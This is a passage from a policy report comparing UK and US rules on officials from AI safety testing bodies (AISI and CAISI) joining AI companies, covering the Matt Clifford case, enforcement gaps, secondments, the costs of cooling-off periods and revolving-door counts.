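McDonald's reply to Onwurah set out tougher safeguards for a handover period ending on 6 November. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look at how the new business and science department manages conflicts of interest, which is narrower than the review Byrne suggested. In the reply, McDonald gave no general answer to Onwurah's question about when a conflict is too serious for someone to keep both roles.

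The dispute was about whether anyone should hold both jobs, however carefully they behaved. As The Next Web noted, nobody alleged that Clifford had done anything improper.

McDonald's letter doesn't mention the Business Appointment Rules. Because Clifford was still ARIA's chair, the department assessed him under the separate code of conduct for board members of public bodies. His earlier role as the Prime Minister's adviser probably fell outside the Rules too. In *Matt Clifford*, a written answer to Parliament, Clark (2025) confirmed that ministers had appointed Clifford directly and that the role was unpaid. The UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) states that direct appointees are "not civil servants". That guidance came out after he stepped down as adviser, but the UK government's *Direct appointments* (2022) had already placed direct appointees under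 the board members' code.

A letter of appointment could still have imposed similar limits by agreement. The terms DSIT published for Clifford's adviser role mostly concern his investments. For ten weeks after the role ended, he could not make investment decisions or advise his venture capital firm, and he had a duty to protect confidential information. The terms contain no waiting period for a new job and no lobbying ban. The government's model letter for direct appointees also has neither, so AISI's chair and vice-chair may be equally free to join an AI company if ministers appointed them directly.

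A junior civil servant who sat in on one meeting with Anthropic must apply before joining the company, but the Prime Minister's AI adviser apparently did not have to.

### Penalties and enforcement

Critics often say that former officials face little penalty for breaking the Rules. The Cabinet Office treats starting or announcing a job before the final decision as a breach, and the Civil Service Commission publishes details of breaches on its website and in its annual report. The Rules set no fine. Anderson (2025), a government whip in the House of Lords, writes that former ministers who commit a serious breach must now repay their severance pay. The letter is dated February 2025 but appears to come from 2026, and it mentions no equivalent penalty for officials.

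It is uncertain whether a court would enforce a condition against a former civil servant. The Rules form part of the employment contract, which gives a department grounds to sue. But English courts generally enforce limits on a former employee's work only if those limits protect a legitimate interest and go no further than is reasonable. A court would probably be more willing to enforce a six-month ban on working on the subject of a rival's confidential tests than a two-year ban on joining any AI company. The department would also have to discover the breach and be willing to sue a former colleague.

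The duty to protect official information has stronger legal backing, because disclosure can be a crime under the Official Secrets Act. This helps if a leaver hands over a document, but much less if a researcher is only guided by what they remember.

The best defence of the current system is that employers have their own reasons to comply. Anthropic promised ACOBA in writing that it would follow the conditions placed on Booth-Smith and leave lobbying to other staff. A company that wants government contracts and early contact with AISI would be foolish to break such a promise openly. Public embarrassment can also have a quick effect, as Clifford's resignation showed. But Clifford was well known and the news was public. Few people would notice if a junior researcher broke a condition that the department had never published.

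### Departments judging their own staff

The people who decide most cases may have worked with the applicant, and their department may want good relations with the company. DSIT was in that position with McGregor. It had led the government's agreement with Anthropic, and it then exempted work on that agreement from the lobbying ban.

An outside decision-maker seems to make the terms stricter. The Cabinet Office recommended only the standard conditions for Booth-Smith, and ACOBA added the ban on engaging with government. For Potter, the Cabinet Office suggested the standard conditions and a limit on the subjects he could work on. The Commission accepted both and added a ban on initiating contact. These are only two cases, and both men were very senior, but in each the independent body saw a risk of influence that the Cabinet Office's proposals did not fully cover.

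Departments know more about an applicant's work than an outside body does. ACOBA and the Commission relied on the Cabinet Office to tell them whom the applicant had met and what the applicant had seen. An outside body would depend even more on AISI to tell it, for example, whether a test result would still be useful to a competitor in six months.

A sensible compromise would be to leave routine cases with departments and send the Commission any case in which an AISI evaluator has seen a rival's confidential information. The Commission's new audits could achieve some of this at less cost if they check whether the conditions were strong enough as well as whether officials filled in the forms.

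### Secondments

An official can go on secondment to a company without applying under the Rules. The Cabinet Office applies the Rules to jobs that people take up "after leaving the Civil Service", and an official on loan has not left. If AISI lent a researcher to an AI company for a year, the researcher could start with no waiting period or lobbying ban, even if both would have applied had they resigned to make the same move.

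The Rules would apply if the researcher later resigned to join the company permanently, but a waiting period would achieve little by then, because the researcher would already have spent a year there with any knowledge they had of its rivals. The civil service keeps some control during a secondment, because the official remains bound by the Civil Service Code and the department can set terms in the secondment agreement. Departments could close most of the gap by including in that agreement the conditions they would impose on a leaver.

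### Favours before the job offer

The Rules are weakest against an official who treats a company leniently in the hope of working there. DSIT told McGregor and Shafi to withdraw from live policy work, but it could do so only after learning of their plans. An evaluator might hope for an offer for months before speaking to a recruiter.

ACOBA recorded that Booth-Smith had applied for an advertised job and had made no decisions specific to Anthropic. DSIT doesn't state in its entries whether a job was advertised, when talks began or what decisions the person had made about the company. Nothing in the entries suggests that anyone did a future employer a favour, but they contain too little detail to rule it out.

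Making staff wait longer between leaving AISI and joining an AI company would only slightly reduce the temptation to go easy on a possible future employer, since the job would still be available after the wait. AISI could do more by having several people check each evaluation and asking staff to declare job talks early. Evaluators also have a reason to be strict, because an AI company hiring safety researchers should want people who find problems.

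### The cost of longer bans

After Clifford's move, the campaigner Tom Darling called for a legally binding cooling-off period for policymakers who join companies they were meant to regulate or design policy around. Darling argued in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* that British startups would have to compete for government contracts against a lobbyist who knew every important politician and official. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy said, according to The Next Web, that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution.

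These are good reasons to restrict people who shaped policy, but they apply less well to an engineer who ran tests. A single long ban for everyone would also make it much harder for AISI to recruit. If staff on its 24-month appointments had to wait another year before returning to industry, they would be away for three years in total. Methods in the field can go out of date within months, so many of the best candidates would probably turn the job down.

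Paying people during the wait would help, and it need not be very expensive. If 50 technical staff left AISI for AI companies every year, paying each of them £90,000 for a full year's wait would cost about £4.5 million, or 7% of AISI's annual budget of £66 million. Fifty is about half of AISI's technical staff, and surely more than would leave. A three-month wait would cost a quarter as much. But the pay would not make up for a year away from research, so a short paid wait for people who have recently seen the secrets of their new employer's rivals looks better than a long one for all leavers.

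The department responsible for AISI could publish more about its decisions with almost no burden on recruits. Each year it could report how many staff at every grade applied to join AI companies, how many applications it refused and what conditions it set, without naming junior staff. Because so few people leave, it might have to group some companies together to protect leavers' privacy.

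## How US law treats the same move

A researcher who leaves the US counterpart of AISI for an AI company needs nobody's permission and can start the next day. US law mostly restricts how people deal with the government after they leave it, rather than which jobs they take, and the most serious penalty is prison. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees ethics rules for the federal executive branch, explained in an archived summary titled *18 U.S.C. § 207* that none of that law's seven restrictions stops anyone from accepting a job with any employer.

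AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff learn the same kinds of secrets as AISI's. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most documents about its testing use the older name.

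### The bans on representing a new employer

Section 207 of the federal criminal code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, has two bans that apply to former executive branch staff of every grade. The permanent ban prohibits a former official from contacting federal officials on someone else's behalf, with the intent to influence them, about a specific matter on which the former official worked "personally and substantially". It lasts as long as the matter does.

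The two-year ban extends this to specific matters that were pending under the leaver's responsibility in their last year of service, even if they took no part. It affects supervisors, because OGE does not treat other staff as responsible for their own assignments for this purpose. Under OGE's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States*, a manager who steps aside from a case is still responsible for it.

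Senior officials face a further one-year ban on contacting their old department or agency to seek official action on any matter, including one that arose after they left. Seniority usually depends on pay. The 2026 threshold is $197,220, which is 86.5% of the $228,000 rate for Level II of the Executive Schedule. *Salary Table No. 2026-ES* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management's pay table for senior executives, gives the same $228,000 as its highest salary. For "very senior" officials, such as cabinet secretaries and the President's top aides, the ban lasts two years and also covers contact with senior political appointees in other departments.

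These bans don't apply to lobbying Congress, and they allow a former official to help colleagues behind the scenes. OGE gives the example of a former official who joins a contractor whose research contract she used to administer. She may write a paper for the company on whom to contact at her old agency and what to tell them to win more funding. A former CAISI evaluator could do the same for an AI company, as long as someone else delivered the message and didn't attribute it to the evaluator.

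Direct contact is riskier. A former official can break the law by sitting silently in a meeting, if their presence is meant to influence the other side, or by discussing a case with an old boss at a cocktail party. Asking for the date of a hearing is routine, but asking for an earlier date is an attempt to influence. By the same reasoning, a former evaluator could ask CAISI when it planned to finish a test but could not ask it to delay the test.

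The law also exempts people who only supply scientific or technical information, if they follow procedures the agency accepts. This could allow a former evaluator to send CAISI a company's test results, but not to argue about what CAISI should conclude from them.

### When testing a model counts as a specific matter

The permanent and two-year bans apply only to matters that involve a specific outside party, such as a contract, a grant or an investigation. General policies and standards don't count, even if they affect very few companies. OGE gives the example of a proposed rule on a medical device that only three or four manufacturers were making or developing. An official who drafted it could later represent one of those manufacturers on the same rule, because other companies could enter the market. A CAISI official who wrote testing standards for all advanced AI models could therefore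 lobby CAISI about those standards on behalf of OpenAI, unless the one-year ban for senior officials applied.

A test of a company's unreleased model probably does count as a specific matter. CAISI does these tests under agreements with named companies. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, it signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It announced the other three in May 2026. In OGE's closest example, a company gives an agency safety data about a product before applying for approval, and the agency advises it on what further studies to do. OGE treats this as a specific matter, so an official who was substantially involved cannot represent the company when it applies. An evaluator who finds weaknesses in an unreleased model and tells the company about them does something similar. But CAISI does not approve models,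 so no application follows, and the argument that its tests count depends more on the agreements themselves.

How the law applies is less clear when CAISI tests a model that anyone can download, without the developer's involvement. The developer is a specific company, but it has no agreement or other dealings with the government over the test. The test might still count as an "investigation", one of the matters the law lists.

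The evaluator's role matters too. In another of OGE's examples, a programmer at a trade agency writes software for analysing complaints, then enters the data on one complaint and passes the results to a colleague. OGE concludes that she has not participated substantially in that complaint. A CAISI engineer who only ran a standard set of tests could make the same argument, but someone who chose the tests or interpreted the results could not.

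A former evaluator may also want to represent the company over its next model. OGE normally treats a contract as a single matter, even if it covers many pieces of work, but an agency can split a large contract if the pieces are distinct enough. In OGE's example, a Navy engineer who oversaw the clean-up of an oil spill in Maine could later represent the contractor on removing lead paint in Connecticut under the same contract. Someone who had helped to award or oversee the whole contract could not. Tests of two models from one company are more alike than those two jobs, so the next test may not count as a new matter.

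CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Under OGE's rules, an amended agreement usually still counts as the same matter unless its objectives or nature have fundamentally changed. Someone who worked on a 2024 agreement would need advice from an ethics official before contacting CAISI about the renegotiated version.

### Job talks and contractors

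US law is stricter than the UK Rules about the period before an official leaves. Under section 208 of the criminal code, officials commit a crime if they work on a matter that affects the financial interests of a company with which they are negotiating a job. The Office of Government Ethics' conduct rules require officials to stop working on such matters even earlier, such as when they send a CV or give a recruiter any answer other than a refusal. The UK Rules don't explicitly require officials to do this.

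Officials who file public financial disclosure reports must also tell their ethics office within three business days of starting job negotiations with a private employer. The rule covers senior executives but few ordinary researchers.

One US law comes close to a UK waiting period. Under 41 U.S.C. 2104, officials who had certain key roles in a contract worth more than $10 million, such as awarding it or managing the programme, cannot accept pay from that contractor for a year. They can still take a job in a part of the company that doesn't make similar products. The law should rarely affect CAISI's evaluators, because CAISI's entire budget is $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It is more likely to affect officials who buy AI systems for the armed forces.

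### The researcher and the deputy director at CAISI

Suppose the Grade 7 researcher and the deputy director from the earlier examples had worked at CAISI instead and left on the same date, 31 March 2027.

The researcher would have to stop working on the hiring company's models after replying with interest to the recruiter in January. They would not have to file an application, the government would not consult rivals, and the new job could start on 1 April. The researcher could never represent the company to the government about the tests they had worked on. The two-year ban would not affect the researcher, who supervised nobody, and the one-year ban would not apply because the highest salary on ordinary federal pay scales is well below $197,220 before local supplements. The researcher could work on the company's models from the first day, including on problems that CAISI's tests had found.

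The deputy director could also start on 1 April, three months earlier than in the UK example. Until 31 March 2029, they could not represent the company on any specific matter that had been pending under them in their last year, and they could never represent it on specific matters in which they had taken a substantial part. But neither ban covers general rules and standards, which make up much of a policy official's work.

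The deputy director's salary would determine whether they could contact CAISI about those general rules. Senior executives earn between $151,661 and $228,000, so a deputy director could be on either side of the threshold. A deputy director earning $198,000 could not seek any official action from their old agency until 31 March 2028, when the assumed UK lobbying ban also ends, but one earning $197,000 could ask CAISI to change its testing standards on their first day at the company.

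The one-year ban also depends on what counts as the old agency. OGE can designate part of a department as separate, so an official might be barred from contacting NIST but not the rest of the Commerce Department. An official formally on loan to another agency counts as an employee of both. According to ABC News, the government had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, but informal reporting probably does not have the same effect.

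US law is clearer than the UK Rules about temporary staff and advisers. Section 207 expressly covers "special Government employees", who are experts and advisers serving for a limited number of days, with or without pay. An American in Matt Clifford's position as an unpaid adviser would probably have been a special Government employee and subject to the permanent ban. People whom companies lend to the government under a formal exchange scheme face the one-year contact ban whatever their salary.

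### How the two systems compare

| | UK Business Appointment Rules | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Needed if a trigger applies, and for every job at SCS3 and above | Not needed |
| Delay before starting | Possible, decided case by case | None, apart from the one-year ban on pay from some contractors |
| Limits on contact | Lobbying bans, typically of one or two years | Permanent or two-year bans on specific matters, plus a wider ban of one or two years for senior staff |
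| Publication | Summaries of decisions on SCS1 and SCS2, and letters for more senior staff | No routine publication of moves |
| Penalty | No fine, but publicity and possibly a claim for breach of contract | Prison, fines or civil penalties |

A person who breaks section 207 or 208 can face up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the breach was wilful. The government can instead sue for up to $50,000 per violation, or the amount the person was paid for the prohibited conduct if that is higher. Prosecutors bring few such cases, but the threat of a criminal record probably makes people more careful than the threat of a critical letter does.

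The UK approach, though, better addresses the risk that model testers will use what they know about a new employer's rivals, because section 207 covers contact with government. Other federal laws protect classified information and trade secrets, but nobody has to consider before the move whether the researcher could avoid using what they know. A UK department must consider this and can delay the job, although its decisions may be less consistent than a fixed statutory ban.

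The US approach relies on departing employees to ask ethics officials for advice and follow it. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stronger ethics rules, analysed compliance data and concluded in *The Documented Decline of Ethics and Accountability in Federal Agencies* that agency ethics offices had become significantly less effective since Trump returned to office.

### Presidential ethics pledges

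Presidents have sometimes added stricter limits by requiring their political appointees to sign an ethics pledge. Trump revoked Joe Biden's pledge in January 2025 without replacing it, and none appears to be in force now. Trump's first-term pledge included a five-year ban on lobbying by former appointees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*.

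Trump cancelled that pledge as he left office in 2021. Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm* pointed out that this in effect released his former staff from it. A five-year pledge does little to restrict people if the President can cancel it just as they start to leave. The pledges bound political appointees, so a career researcher at CAISI would not have signed one.

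### Moves from US government to AI companies

The closest US parallel to a senior AISI official joining an AI company is Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic. Kelly was the first head of the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and left in early 2025. The institute had signed its testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024, while she was in charge, so the agreement was almost certainly under her responsibility in her last year. The law did not prevent her from taking the job, but it would bar her from representing Anthropic to the government about the agreement until early 2027, or permanently if she took a substantial part in it.

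The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reported that Anthropic also hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that Ben Buchanan, who had worked on AI policy and export controls in the Biden White House, was advising the company by mid-2025.

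The US government publishes no list of such moves, so the fullest count comes from the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against them and wants a future Democratic administration to keep people from the AI industry out of senior posts. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior officials on 3 August. Its newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at more than 100 on 12 August, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta.

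Some of the listed jobs involve selling to government or working closely with it. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Defense Department official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. In the UK, before such a move, a department or the Civil Service Commission would have had to consider whether the job was compatible with a lobbying ban.

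The tracker can't show how common these moves are, because its researchers started with AI companies and searched for former officials, and defined the industry broadly enough to include investors, consultants and chipmakers. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team Where Are They* instead started with 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy, and found that most of the top ones had gone to universities and think tanks. The tracker also covers only senior people from one administration, so, like the UK's published lists, it misses most of the staff who test models.

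It is also uncertain how much influence the companies gained. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff aggravated Trump officials working on AI, and that by June 2025 the company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. Political contacts can lose their value after an election, but knowledge of how agencies work lasts longer, and US law lets former officials share much of it with the company's lobbyists. The Revolving Door Project put Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying at $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, plus $1.54 million for outside firms.
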